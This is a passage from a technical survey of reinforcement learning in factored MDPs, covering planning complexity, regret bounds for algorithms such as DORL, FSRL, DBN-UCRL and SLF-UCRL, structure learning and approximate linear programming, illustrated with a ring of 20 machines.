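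If acceptance earns a reward of 1, the optimal value is 1 when the statement is true and close to 0 when it is false. A planner that estimated the value to within 1/3 could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, so approximate planning is PSPACE-hard even with small scopes, bounded rewards and a polynomial horizon.

These are all worst-case results, so they do not show that planning for the ring is hard. They also do not rule out planners that do well on many models, such as the approximate linear programming methods of Guestrin and colleagues.

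### A short model without a short value function

Approximate planning would be easier if every compact model had a compact value function, because a planner could then search among compact candidates. In the ring example, the simplest kind of compact value function, a sum of local terms, quickly stops being exact.

When only two rewards remain, the value of a state is 1/20 times the sum of three numbers: the number of machines up now, the number expected to be up at the next step without a repair, and the gain from the best repair. The first two are sums of local terms. The gain depends on all 20 machines together, because it is 0.05 if all machines are up, 0.9525 if some are down but no two neighbours are both down, and 0.9762 if two neighbours are both down.

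This value function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each ignore at least one machine. The proof takes the sum of a function's values over all states with an even number of failures and subtracts the sum over all states with an odd number. If the function ignores a machine, the result is zero, because states that differ only in that machine cancel in pairs. The result is therefore also zero for any sum of such functions, but it is −0.044 for the ring's value function.

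The value function is not local, but it is still simple because the three-case rule for the gain is short. Longer horizons allow more complicated dependence, especially in networks where influence spreads faster than in the ring. If each variable depends on three others, it may depend on 3^t variables after t steps, so in a system of 20 variables, three steps can be enough for each variable to depend on all of them.

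Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, construct an MDP with simple rules whose value function is hard to compute. The state of their 3-SAT MDP contains a formula with n variables and n clauses, an assignment and a counter. At the first step the agent may give up, which earns 0.5 at the end of the episode. Otherwise it sets the n variables one at a time and earns 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if not. The optimal value at the start is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.5 if not, and the best first action also depends on whether it is satisfiable.

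Logic circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can compute the transitions and rewards of this MDP, but computing the optimal first action or its value is NP-complete. The formula is part of the state, so a single model covers all formulas of a given size and one policy has to handle them all. But the reward depends on the whole formula, so the example is not a factored MDP with small scopes.

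A value function can also be more complicated than an optimal policy. In another construction by Feng and Zhong, the state contains a circuit, and the agent chooses which gate to evaluate next. Constant-depth circuits can compute both the model and an optimal policy, but the value of the initial state equals the output of the circuit it contains, which is P-complete to compute. P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms but probably no fast parallel ones.

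Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had proved a related separation without unproved assumptions. They describe MDPs whose models can be computed by small constant-depth circuits but whose optimal action values require exponentially large constant-depth circuits. Feng and Zhong point out that the gap is narrow, because small constant-depth circuits can compute these values if they are allowed to use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

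The strongest result for factored MDPs comes from the Arthur–Merlin construction, which has constant-size scopes. Allender and colleagues prove that, unless polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in PSPACE, there is a family of factored MDPs for which no polynomial-size circuit computes a policy that earns even a polynomial fraction of the optimum. They contrast this with colouring a graph in three colours, where a solution may be hard to find but is always short if it exists.

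In the proof, a small circuit for a good policy could take Merlin's place. A polynomial-size circuit could then simulate the whole conversation several times and check whether Arthur ever accepts, which would solve the original PSPACE problem. The same argument excludes a planner that never writes down a policy but calculates each action in polynomial time when the agent asks for it, because a polynomial-size circuit could do the same calculation. Liberatore (2004) obtained a similar result for exact policies under a different assumption about complexity classes.

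A value function with a compact description would not guarantee efficient learning either, because learning can be intractable even when the optimal values are a weighted sum of known features.

### Choosing the best model from a confidence set

UCRL-Factored has a further difficulty because it chooses the transition probabilities as well as the policy. This choice is easy in a flat MDP. For a fixed state and action, the expected value of the next state is linear in the next-state probabilities, and an L1 confidence set is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. The planner only has to move as much probability as the set allows to the next state with the highest value.

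In a factored MDP the probability of a next state is a product of unknown numbers. Suppose that two machines will be up with probabilities p and q, each known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the value is 1 if they have the same status and 0 otherwise. The expected value is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq.

This equals 0.52 when p and q are both 0.4 and also when both are 0.6, but only 0.5 at the midpoint. The slope there is zero in both p and q, so gradient ascent has no direction to move in. With m variables, the expected value of the next state is a polynomial of degree up to m. The same unknown probabilities recur at every transition in an episode, so for the ring with H = 10 the degree can reach 9 × 20 = 180.

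The set of product distributions is not convex either. An equal mixture of "both machines up" and "both machines down" makes the two machines' statuses perfectly correlated, whereas a product distribution would make them independent.

Finding the best model in a set can be NP-hard even when each model is trivial to solve. An example is an MDP with only one action, so there is no policy to choose. Its first step sets n binary variables independently, with probabilities that the learner has never observed and that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The next step gives the same reward for each satisfied clause of a 3-SAT formula. The expected reward is easy to compute for given probabilities, because each clause involves only three variables, but an optimistic planner has to find the probabilities that maximize it. Since the expected reward is linear in each probability separately, some maximum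 sets every probability to 0 or 1, which gives an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

Deng and colleagues identify these products as a main obstacle to efficient optimistic planning and note that even quadratic optimization is NP-hard in general. Delgado and colleagues (2011) had encountered the same non-convex problem in their planner for factored MDPs with imprecise probabilities.

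## DORL: optimistic learning with an ordinary planner

UCRL-Factored has to search a confidence set for the most rewarding model, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing so. Xu and Tewari (2020) avoid this search in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*. Their algorithm for the average-reward setting, DORL ("discrete optimism reinforcement learning"), builds one larger factored MDP in which the agent chooses both an action and the direction of the error in each uncertain probability. DORL can then run an ordinary planner on this MDP.

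### Turning uncertainty into an action

For each row of a transition table, DORL computes the observed frequency of every next value and an error allowance for it. It subtracts the allowances from the frequencies and gives everything it has removed to a single target value. Suppose that a machine can be good, worn or broken, and that one row of its table looks like this:

| | good | worn | broken |
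|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Error allowance | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Pushed towards "good" | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Pushed towards "worn" | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Pushed towards "broken" | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The allowances add up to 0.24, and this much probability moves to the target. The pushed probability of "good" is 0.64, above the 0.60 its allowance permits, so a pushed row can lie slightly outside the confidence set. This increases the regret bound by only a constant factor, because the L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most twice the sum of the allowances.

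In the enlarged MDP, an action consists of a real action and one target value for each variable, and the state space stays the same. Each transition table also depends on its own variable's target, so every scope grows by one variable and a table with J rows grows to at most JK rows. In the ring of 20 machines, each scope goes from three variables to four and each table from 8 rows to 16. Rewards need no targets, because DORL adds an allowance to each estimated local reward.

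DORL is even more optimistic than UCRL-Factored in one respect. A row of machine 8's table applies in many states of the ring, and a single model must use the same probabilities in all of them. In DORL's enlarged MDP, the agent can shift the row's probabilities towards "up" in one state and towards "down" in another, so DORL does not need to find one consistent model.

However, DORL moves the computational difficulty into the planner. Planning is trivial in the earlier one-action MDP, whose n unknown bit probabilities encode a 3-SAT problem. But DORL's version of it has 2^n combinations of targets, and finding the best one when the bits are completely unknown means solving the 3-SAT problem. Xu and Tewari write that any planner that efficiently solves the original MDP can also solve the enlarged one. This is true of a planner that handles every factored MDP of a given scope size, but not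 of one that exploits special features of the original.

### Why the enlarged model is optimistic

The regret proof requires the best average reward in the enlarged MDP to be at least as high as the true optimum. This holds if, for each state and action, the true distributions of the m variables' next values lie within the allowances. The agent can then replace the first variable's distribution with a pushed one, leaving the others unchanged, without lowering the expected value of the next state. This is because the pushed distribution first gives each value no more than its true probability, then puts all the remaining probability on one value, and the agent can pick the value that leads to the best expected future. Repeating this for every variable gives a full set of targets whose expected value is at least the true one.

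The published proof shifts every variable's probabilities toward the single state with the highest value, wherever the agent is. This shortcut can fail when there is more than one variable. Suppose that two machines are each up with probability 0.4, with an allowance of 0.1 for each status. Let the value be 1 if both are up, 0.9 if both are down and 0 otherwise.

| Targets | Probability that each machine is up | Expected value |
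|---|---|---|
| none (true model) | 0.4 | 0.484 |
| both up, the best state | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| both down | 0.3 | 0.531 |

Aiming at the best state lowers the expected value here, because it makes a mismatch between the machines more likely. Rosenberg and Mansour use the same shortcut in their proof. DORL's guarantee still holds because the planner can choose different targets in each state, and targeting "both down" gives an optimistic value.

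The same argument shows that the agent can travel between states at least as fast in the enlarged MDP as in the real one, by choosing targets that shorten the expected remaining travel time. The enlarged MDP's diameter is therefore at most D, which also bounds the span of its value function when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Learning without restarts

Because the environment never restarts, DORL needs a rule for when to compute a new policy. UCRL2, the flat algorithm, does so whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, but a factored MDP has exponentially many such pairs. DORL instead uses a fixed schedule, keeping its k-th policy for k/J steps, rounded up. On the ring, it follows each of the first eight policies for one step, each of the next eight for two steps, and so on.

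This timetable is a compromise between changing policy often, which can lose up to about D in reward each time, and running one policy for so long that its counts are outdated. After T steps, DORL has used about √(2JT) policies, and the latest has run for about √(2T/J) steps. On the ring, DORL calls the planner 4,000 times in a million steps and runs no policy for longer than 500 steps.

With high probability, the regret of DORL is at most of order

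D(l + m√K)√(JT),

up to logarithms, where l is the number of reward terms. The proof actually gives a slightly better bound, in which D multiplies only the transition part m√K. In a flat MDP the bound becomes DS√(AT), the same as for UCRL2.

Xu and Tewari prove the same bound for posterior sampling without episodes, as an average over a prior that includes only MDPs with diameter at most D. The proof depends on the fixed timetable and uses the same lemma as the episodic proof. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) states this lemma for the data available when a model is drawn. If what the learner saw while using a model affected how long it kept that model, the differences in optimal average reward between the drawn models and the true one might no longer cancel.

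Replanning whenever the count of one of the 160 rows in the ring's local tables doubles requires fewer calls to the planner in the long run. In a billion steps, the learner replans at most about 4,800 times, compared with about 126,000 for DORL. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces the number of calls further for linear MDPs, whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. Its algorithm makes only on the order of H log T calls, or H log log T in one version, to a planner and to a procedure that fits models to data. Its regret grows like T^(3/4), faster than DORL's √T.

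### Diameter and span in products of independent parts

The factor D makes DORL's bound very large for some easy problems. The ring's diameter is at least about 1,290, so even without constants and logarithms the bound falls below T only after about 3 × 10^10 steps.

Xu and Tewari use two independent four-state cycles to show that the diameter can be very misleading. The positions on each cycle are numbered from 0 to 3, and every action moves the agent one place clockwise or anticlockwise on each cycle. The agent can reach any position on one cycle in at most two steps. But each step changes the parity of both positions, so the parity of their sum never changes. The agent therefore can never reach (0, 1) from (0, 0), and the diameter of the combined MDP is infinite. If the move on each cycle fails independently with probability 0.001, the diameter becomes finite, but just changing the parity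 of the sum takes about 500 steps on average.

None of this makes the task harder. Suppose each part earns 1/2 whenever it is at position 0. The best policy moves each part between 0 and a neighbouring position. If both parts start at position 2, the agent needs two steps to bring them to 0 and loses a reward of 1 compared with starting at 0. The bias span is therefore 1. In general, if the rewards of independent MDPs add up, the span of their product is the sum of their spans. If the total reward is the average of their rewards, the span is the average of their spans and does not grow with the number of MDPs.

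Xu and Tewari also define a factored span. Write h(s) for the bias of state s, its advantage in cumulative reward over the long run. The factored span of variable i is

sp_i = the largest change in h(s) that changing variable i alone can cause,

and Q is the sum of sp_i over all m variables. Q is never less than the ordinary span and never more than m times the span. For independent parts, Q equals the span. In the two cycles, each part can change h by at most 1/2, so Q is 1.

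The earlier proofs multiply the error in each transition table by the span or diameter of the whole value function, which is wasteful. A wrong distribution for variable i can change the expected value by at most its L1 error times sp_i. Using this inequality, Xu and Tewari prove a regret bound of order

Q√(KJT)

for another algorithm, FSRL ("factored-span reinforcement learning").

FSRL is not oracle-efficient. Like UCRL-Factored, it searches the confidence set for the model with the highest average reward, but it must also reject any model whose Q exceeds a user-supplied limit, which an ordinary planner does not enforce. DORL's enlarged MDP does not solve this problem, because its value function may have a much larger Q than that of the true MDP.

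The corresponding lower bound is of order √(span · JT) and holds for structures in which each variable depends on itself. The proof divides the problem into independent parts and gives each the hard two-state MDP that Auer and colleagues used for flat learners. The regret on each part is at least of order √(span · JT), and averaging the rewards over the parts does not change this order. In this construction Q equals the span, so FSRL's bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(QK).

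### Experiments with four and seven machines

Xu and Tewari compare DORL and posterior sampling with factored R-max on simulated computer networks. The networks have four or seven machines, arranged in a circle or in three branches, and the largest have 128 states. Each experiment has 20 runs of up to 30,000 steps. All three learners use an approximate planner that represents the value of a state as a weighted sum of the machines' statuses. The regret calculation uses the exact optimum.

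DORL and posterior sampling perform about equally well in three of the four networks, all but the four-machine, three-branch one. Posterior sampling beats factored R-max. Both of Xu and Tewari's algorithms find near-optimal policies with the approximate planner, although their theorems assume an accurate one.

The experiments use much smaller error allowances than the proof does. In the theorem, the allowance for a probability estimate p̂ after n observations is

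√(18 p̂ log c / n) + 18 log c / n,

or p̂ itself if that is smaller. The number c depends on the table sizes, the time and the permitted failure probability. For the ring after 10,000 steps, with a failure probability of 5%, log c is about 20. Take the row in which machine 8 is up, machine 7 is down and there is no repair, with an observed frequency of 0.475. Until this row has about 1,800 observations, the agent can still push the probability all the way to 0 or 1.

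Xu and Tewari treat the coefficient 18 as tunable and report that 0.03 worked best for DORL. With this value, 400 observations give an allowance of about 0.028 for the same row, roughly one standard error. The tuned learner's optimism is therefore about the size of a typical estimation error, and the theorem's regret guarantee no longer applies. Xu and Tewari also tuned Factored R-max, setting its threshold for treating a row as known to 300 observations in one network and 500 in the other three.

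### Choosing the targets one at a time

The enlarged MDP has small scopes but exponentially many actions. For the ring, 21 real actions times 2^20 combinations of targets gives about 22 million actions. Rosenberg and Mansour point out that almost all existing approximate planners rely on a small action set, because they choose an action by comparing the estimated values of all the actions.

Their variant, NFA-DORL (for "non-factored actions"), spreads each real step over m + 2 smaller ones:

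1. The agent chooses a real action, and the state stores it.
2. For each variable in turn, the agent chooses a target value. The variable's next value comes from the row pushed towards that target, and the state stores the result.
3. In the final small step, the stored values become the new state.

A counter in the state tracks the current small step. An extra bit records whether the agent has ever chosen an action not allowed at that step, such as a repair when it should choose a target. After such a choice the agent earns no more reward, so the optimal policy avoids it.

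The number of actions the planner compares is now at most the number of real actions or the number of values per variable, whichever is larger. For the ring, this is 21 instead of 22 million. But the planning problem is longer and has more variables. The ring's state grows from 20 variables to 43, each real step becomes 22 steps, and scopes grow by up to three variables.

In this model, the agent sees the new values of earlier variables before it chooses the target for the next one, which it could not do in DORL's model. The extra information can only increase its optimism. It also simplifies the proof of optimism, because each choice concerns just one variable. The regret can still be bounded because the agent commits to the real action before seeing any of the new values, and each pushed row remains close to its estimate.

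The regret bound has the same form as DORL's, but each table has a separate row for every action, as in Kearns and Koller's count. In the ring, each table grows from 8 rows to 4 × 21 = 84, which increases the bound by a factor of about 3.2.

### Smaller confidence sets

Talebi, Jonsson and Maillard (2021) reduce regret in the average-reward setting by another route, in *Improved Exploration in Factored Average-Reward MDPs*. Their algorithm, DBN-UCRL, uses the Bernstein-type intervals for individual probabilities described earlier. Its regret bound also replaces D with a factored diameter. For a given scope value, this is the longest expected journey between two states that could both come next when the scope has that value. The leading transition term is of order

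Σ_i √(T × Σ over rows of D_row² (K_row − 1)),

where D_row is the factored diameter for that row and K_row is the number of next values that are actually possible. A deterministic row adds nothing to this term.

Talebi and colleagues give an example with two agents, each moving along a line of n states. Both agents must be at the second-to-last state before either can take the action that leads to a large reward. The ordinary diameter is of order n²/δ², where δ is a small transition probability, whereas the factored diameter is at most 4/δ² for any n. With m agents, the ratio between the two diameters grows like n^m.

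The ring benefits less because any machine not under repair can be up or down at the next step, so every state can follow every other and the factored diameter equals D. The bound still halves, because repairs always succeed and the four repair rows of each table therefore drop out of it.

Talebi and colleagues prove that, for a product of independent MDPs, DBN-UCRL's regret is at most the sum of the regret bounds for the parts, where each bound uses that part's own diameter. This removes the problem that the two cycles illustrate. Unlike FSRL, DBN-UCRL does not need an upper bound on the span as an input.

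The statistical improvement requires a lot of computation. To plan optimistically, DBN-UCRL sorts all the states by value and moves as much probability as its intervals allow to the best ones. It limits the probability of each joint next state, which avoids searching over products of unknown numbers but requires a list with one entry per state.

The table compares the bounds for the transition part of the regret. It omits constants and logarithms, and the ring column also omits the common factor √T.

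| Algorithm | Regret bound | Ring | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORL | Dm√(KJT) | 80D | ordinary planner, exponentially many factored actions |
| Posterior sampling | Dm√(KJT), averaged over the prior | 80D | ordinary planner |
| NFA-DORL | Dm√(KJT), with a row for every action | 259D | ordinary planner, few actions |
| FSRL | Q√(KJT) | 4Q | constrained search over models |
| DBN-UCRL | Σ_i √(T Σ D_row²(K_row − 1)) | 40D | sweep through every state |

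Talebi and colleagues test DBN-UCRL on seven-machine networks and on versions of RiverSwim in which two or three swimmers share a bonus reward. It has much lower regret than UCRL-Factored and than a flat learner with the same kind of intervals. Posterior sampling has even lower average regret in most tests, but its results vary widely between runs in RiverSwim, and it had the advantage of being given the reward function. The tests did not include DORL.

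For flat MDPs, Zamir and colleagues have since proved average-reward bounds that shrink when the environment is less random, both with and without prior knowledge of the span. For factored MDPs in the episodic setting, Rosenberg and Mansour consider it difficult to match FMDP-BF's regret with an oracle-efficient algorithm.

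## SLF-UCRL: learning when the dependencies are unknown

The regret-minimising algorithms described so far must be given the scopes. Rosenberg and Mansour remove this requirement with SLF-UCRL ("structure learn factored UCRL"), the first algorithm with a √T regret bound for factored MDPs with unknown scopes. The learner knows the variables and an upper limit ζ on scope size, but must find out which variables influence which.

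Let n be the total number of state and action factors. For the ring of 20 machines, n = 40, so each machine has C(40, 3) = 9,880 possible scopes of three factors, only one of which is right.

### Testing a scope

SLF-UCRL relies on an observation by Strehl and colleagues that adding irrelevant variables to the true scope does not change the probabilities. If the learner splits its data on machine 8 by the status of machine 3 as well as by the true scope, it gets two estimates for each row instead of one, but both have the same expected value.

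Rosenberg and Mansour turn this into a test. A scope Z is consistent for a variable if adding any other scope Z' of the same size leaves the estimates nearly unchanged. For every assignment v of values to the variables in Z and Z' together, and every next value w, the test requires

|P̂(w | v) − P̂(w | v[Z])| ≤ 2ε(w | v),

where v[Z] is the part of v that belongs to Z. The allowance ε(w | v) follows DORL's formula, applied to the observations of v but without the upper limit of P̂(w | v). Its logarithmic factor is about 22 for the ring after 100,000 steps with δ = 0.05.

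A wrong scope for machine 8 might contain machine 3's status instead of machine 7's. If machine 7 was up in half of the observations in which machines 3 and 8 are up and machine 8 is not under repair, then machine 8 fails with frequency 0.2875 across all of those observations. When the learner adds machine 7's status, the frequency splits into 0.05 with machine 7 up and 0.525 with it down. Both differ from 0.2875 by 0.2375. The allowance is narrower for rare events, so the learner detects the mistake first in the row with machine 7 up, after about 6,300 observations.

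The true scope passes every such test with high probability, because both estimates in each comparison are close to the same true probability.

Some wrong scopes survive for a long time, but they do little harm. A surviving scope has passed the comparison with the true scope, so both scopes' estimates are within 2ε of the estimate that uses all the variables in the two scopes, and within 4ε of each other. For instance, if machine 7 has been down in only 100 of 10,000 observations, the wrong scope survives and predicts a failure rate of about 0.055. This is nearly right when machine 7 is up but badly wrong when it is down. Each time machine 7 is down, though, the learner gains an observation of the row that differs from the prediction, and a few thousand such observations are enough to expose the error.

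### Letting the policy choose the scopes

The learner now has to be optimistic about the scopes as well as the probabilities. Building an optimistic MDP for every combination of surviving scopes and keeping the best is impractical, because the ring starts with 9,880^20, or about 8 × 10^79, combinations for the transitions alone.

SLF-UCRL avoids this search by extending DORL's enlarged MDP, in which the agent chooses a target value for each variable. The agent now also chooses one surviving scope for each variable and each reward term, and it may choose different scopes for the same machine in different states. Since the true scopes are always among the options, the best policy in this model has a predicted reward at least as high as the true optimal reward.

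The resulting model is no longer factored with small scopes. Machine 8's next status can depend on any of the 40 factors, according to the scope the agent picks. Rosenberg and Mansour restore small scopes by dividing each real step into 2 + log₂ n smaller ones, with the logarithm rounded up:

1. The agent chooses an action, the targets and the scopes. The state stores these choices, along with a separate copy of all n current values for every position in every chosen scope.
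2. In each of the next log₂ n steps, every copy shrinks by half. Each remaining slot keeps one of two values, whichever half contains the variable that the chosen scope requires.
3. One value is left in each copy, always in the same place. The variables then move according to these values and the targets.

For the ring, the copies shrink from 40 values to 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so each real step takes eight small steps. Each choice between two values needs only a small scope, and the final transition needs scopes of ζ + 3 variables. An ordinary planner for factored MDPs can therefore handle the model, which makes SLF-UCRL oracle-efficient. A variant spreads the choices over further steps, as NFA-DORL does.

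But the planner's task is much larger than before. Rosenberg and Mansour count 9,681 state variables for the ring, up from 20. A variable that stores a scope also needs up to 9,880 values. The agent can avoid such large variables by naming the members of a scope one by one, with a bit like NFA-DORL's to rule out scopes that have failed the test.

### The cost of not knowing the scopes

With high probability, the regret of SLF-UCRL is at most of order

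C(n, ζ) · mDJ√(KT),

up to logarithms. This is C(n, ζ)√J times DORL's bound. The factor C(n, ζ) appears because the proof adds up the errors from every scope the agent might choose. The factor √J appears because the test compares tables that combine two scopes, which can have J² rows.

For the ring with 20 machines, SLF-UCRL's bound is about 2.2 × 10^6 D√T, compared with 80D√T for the transition part of DORL's bound. UCRL2, which ignores the factored structure, has a bound of 4.8 × 10^6 D√T, so SLF-UCRL's is only about half as large. At 40 machines, SLF-UCRL's bound is about 190,000 times smaller than UCRL2's, because the number of possible scopes grows like n³ while the number of states grows exponentially.

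Memory use follows the same pattern. SLF-UCRL counts how often each assignment to two combined scopes has occurred, and it computes a new policy whenever one of these counts doubles. For 20 machines there are about 145 million possible assignments, more than the 22 million state-action pairs. For 40 machines there are about 10^10 assignments, fewer than the 4.5 × 10^13 pairs.

Knowing some of the dependencies in advance greatly reduces the number of candidates. If the administrator knows that each machine depends on its own status, its own repair and the status of one other machine, each machine has only 19 candidates instead of 9,880.

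Even when the learner knows the scopes, the local tables and the lower bound on regret grow exponentially with the scope size ζ. A learner that does not know the scopes must also search among C(n, ζ) candidates, and it cannot always shorten the search by finding the relevant variables one at a time. For example, a variable might usually become 1 when an odd number of three other bits are 1, and usually become 0 otherwise. If all combinations of the three bits are equally common, any table that omits one of them shows the variable becoming 1 half the time in every row, so the pattern appears only in a table that includes all three.

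None of this proves that the regret must contain the factor C(n, ζ), and Rosenberg and Mansour leave that question open. They believe a better test could remove √J.

The experiments run SLF-UCRL on rings of four, five and six machines and on a four-machine network with three branches, averaging over ten runs. SLF-UCRL is given the reward scopes but not the transition scopes. Its regret is similar to that of UCRL-Factored, which is given all the scopes, and much lower than that of UCRL2. In the smallest ring, SLF-UCRL eliminates all the wrong scopes within about 20,000 steps. All these networks are small enough to solve by going through every state, so the experiments don't show whether a factored planner could handle the enlarged model.

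### Earlier structure learners

The algorithms that learned scopes before SLF-UCRL have sample-complexity guarantees rather than regret bounds. The first was SLF-Rmax, by Strehl and colleagues. It learns separate tables for each action, so in the ring a scope consists of two statuses and each machine has k = C(20, 2) = 190 candidate scopes. According to *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009), SLF-Rmax needs on the order of k²/ε² observations to find a scope, up to a logarithmic factor.

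Diuk and colleagues reduce this to k/ε² with an algorithm called Met-Rmax. It uses each candidate scope to predict the probability of an outcome, much like forecasting the chance of rain, and the best candidate has the smallest average squared error. If an event has probability 0.05, for example, a forecast of 0.2875 has an expected squared error 0.056 higher than a forecast of 0.05. Met-Rmax drops a candidate once its total error is significantly larger than another's. While the remaining candidates give different predictions for a situation, the algorithm treats it as unknown, and R-max's optimism leads the agent to explore it.

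This method compares two forecasts of the same event, so it doesn't need a table for two combined scopes. Rosenberg and Mansour suggest using it to remove √J from their bound, but they don't know how to fit it into a regret-minimising algorithm. Diuk and colleagues also prove that k/ε² is optimal, up to constants, for choosing among k forecasters when the situations can arrive in any order.

Met-Rmax acts near-optimally on all but order m^(ζ+3) ζAH⁶/ε³ steps, up to logarithmic factors, where ζ counts only state variables. The powers of H and ε are the same as for factored R-max. In a ring of eight machines, each influenced by both neighbours, Met-Rmax found the scopes much faster than SLF-Rmax. Factored R-max, which was given the scopes, learned fastest.

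All of these algorithms need an upper limit on the scope size. Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs*, replace it with a condition on the planning horizon. Their LSE-Rmax looks for the smallest set of variables whose predictions don't change significantly when others are added. The guarantee holds if leaving out a relevant variable when planning over the chosen horizon always lowers the average reward by more than 3ε. It also requires that every policy can reach every state from every other state.

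Chakraborty and Stone argue that guessing a long enough horizon is safer than guessing a scope size, because too long a horizon raises the bound only polynomially, while too large a scope raises it exponentially. The condition is hard to verify in advance, and it fails if some variable has a real but unimportant influence. On an eight-machine ring, LSE-Rmax found the correct scopes in about 400 steps, but it had substantial help from prior knowledge that only the nearest machines could matter and that all the machines behaved alike.

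| Algorithm | What the learner must know | Guarantee | Factor due to unknown scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF-Rmax (2007) | largest scope size | few clearly suboptimal steps | k² observations to find a scope |
| Met-Rmax (2009) | largest scope size | few clearly suboptimal steps | k observations to find a scope |
| LSE-Rmax (2011) | a suitable planning horizon | near-optimal average reward after polynomially many steps | C(m, 2ζ)J² in the number of steps |
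| SLF-UCRL (2020) | largest scope size | regret of order √T | C(n, ζ)√J in the regret |

Rosenberg and Mansour report that Guo and Brunskill also study unknown scope sizes and show that the problem is inherently difficult without further assumptions. Under a condition like Chakraborty and Stone's, SLF-UCRL could start with a small scope size, plan with both that size and its double, and switch to the larger one whenever the predicted rewards differ by more than ε.

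### Models that factor only approximately

The consistency test assumes that some small scope is exactly right. Suppose machine 15 also raises machine 8's failure rate slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06. After a few million observations, the test detects this and rejects every scope of three variables, including the almost perfect one, which leaves SLF-UCRL with no scope to choose.

*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, by Lu, Shi, Chen, Wu and Wierman, allows an imperfect factorization and bounds the resulting error. The error comes from ignoring weak influences, such as machine 15's, and from treating dependent variables as independent. For example, if machines 7 and 8 share a power supply, each may stay up with probability 0.95 and both with probability 0.93, but multiplying the probabilities from their separate tables gives 0.9025.

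Lu and colleagues consider discounted rewards and a learner that can request a sample from any state-action pair. With high probability, their estimate of the optimal values is within

ε + γΔ_P/(1−γ)² + Δ_R/(1−γ)

of the truth, where Δ_P and Δ_R measure how far the factored transitions and rewards are from the true ones. The number of samples needed is of order B/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithms and the cost of learning the rewards. B is at most the total number of rows in the local tables. More data reduce ε but leave the other two terms unchanged.

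The transition term is too small as stated, because Lu and colleagues define Δ_P as the largest error in the probability of any single next state, and in a large state space many tiny errors can add up. For example, each machine might be up half the time at random, while the number of machines up is always even and the reward is 1 whenever this number is even. Separate tables describe each machine correctly but miss that the number is always even. With enough machines, no next state's probability is wrong by more than one in a million, so for γ = 0.9 the error bound is about 0.00009. But the true value of an even state is 10, and the factored model gives 5.5. Replacing Δ_P with half the L1 distance between the true and factored distributions makes the bound hold.

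The corrected bound guarantees a small error only if the model is very accurate. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10, and guaranteeing an error below 1 requires half the L1 distance to stay below about 0.011. If the model ignores one weak influence on each of 20 machines, meeting this limit means that each influence can change a probability by at most about 0.0006. The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound, since one machine rarely affects the whole value.

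The sample bound improves on earlier ones because a single request can provide data for several tables. Lu and colleagues group tables whose scopes don't overlap and sample them together. Finding the grouping that needs the fewest requests is closely related to colouring a graph so that neighbours have different colours. In the ring, neighbouring machines share a variable, so two groups are enough, one for the odd-numbered machines and one for the even-numbered. The 80 rows without repairs then need eight different requests, each repeated many times, instead of 80. Four are actually enough: all machines up, all down, and the two alternating patterns. A learner that acts in the environment gets a similar reduction automatically.

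The best level of factoring depends on the amount of data. Lu and colleagues simulate an environment with four variables of five values each that does not factor exactly. Four separate components give the smallest error with few samples, two components with more, and the unfactored model with a great many. In a wind-farm problem, they treat wind, electricity price and battery charge as separate, ignoring the weak effect of wind on price. With 60,000 samples, about a year of data, this reduces costs by 19.3% compared with an unfactored model.

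Two papers from 2026 reach the same conclusion about the remaining error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the term "weak coupling" for environments in which each variable depends strongly on a few others and only weakly on the rest, and notes that more data never eliminates the factorization error. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a different factored model, based on a tensor decomposition. Its upper bound on the number of samples needed is polynomially smaller for the factored class than for the unfactored one, but an error again remains if the true model lies outside the factored class. The comparison is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that learning without the factorization takes more samples.

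Approximate factorization reduces the number of samples needed but not the computation. Lu and colleagues' main algorithm multiplies the local tables into a joint model and runs value iteration over every state. They also give a version of Q-learning, which updates value estimates directly from samples without building a model. This version assembles each imagined next state from parts of different samples. It needs about as many samples as the main algorithm, but it still stores a value for every state-action pair.

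## Approximate linear programming: planning with sums of local value functions

Planning in a factored MDP is intractable in the worst case, but a particular model's value function may be close to a sum of local functions. Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, showed how to compute with such sums without listing the states. Guestrin and colleagues used this idea to build a planner for known models with discounted rewards. It looks for the best weights for a given set of local functions, and it runs in polynomial time when the variables are loosely enough connected.

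### From the Bellman equation to a linear program

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. The optimal value function solves the following one:

minimize Σ α(s) V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) V(s') for every state s and action a.

The weights α(s) are positive and add up to 1. If V satisfies all the constraints, replacing it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation never raises it in any state. Repeating this replacement converges to the optimal value function V*, so V is at least as high as V* in every state. Since V* also satisfies the constraints, it minimizes the objective for any choice of α. For the ring of 20 machines, the program has 1,048,576 unknowns and 22,020,096 constraints.

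Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed in 1985 to restrict V to a weighted sum of fixed basis functions,

V(s) = Σ w_j h_j(s),

and to solve for the weights w_j. This method is called approximate linear programming. If every basis function has a small scope, V is a factored linear value function. The simplest choice for the ring is a constant function h_0 = 1 and, for each machine i, a function h_i that is 1 when the machine is up and 0 when it is down. This leaves 21 unknowns. Including the constant guarantees that the program has a solution, because a large enough constant satisfies every constraint.

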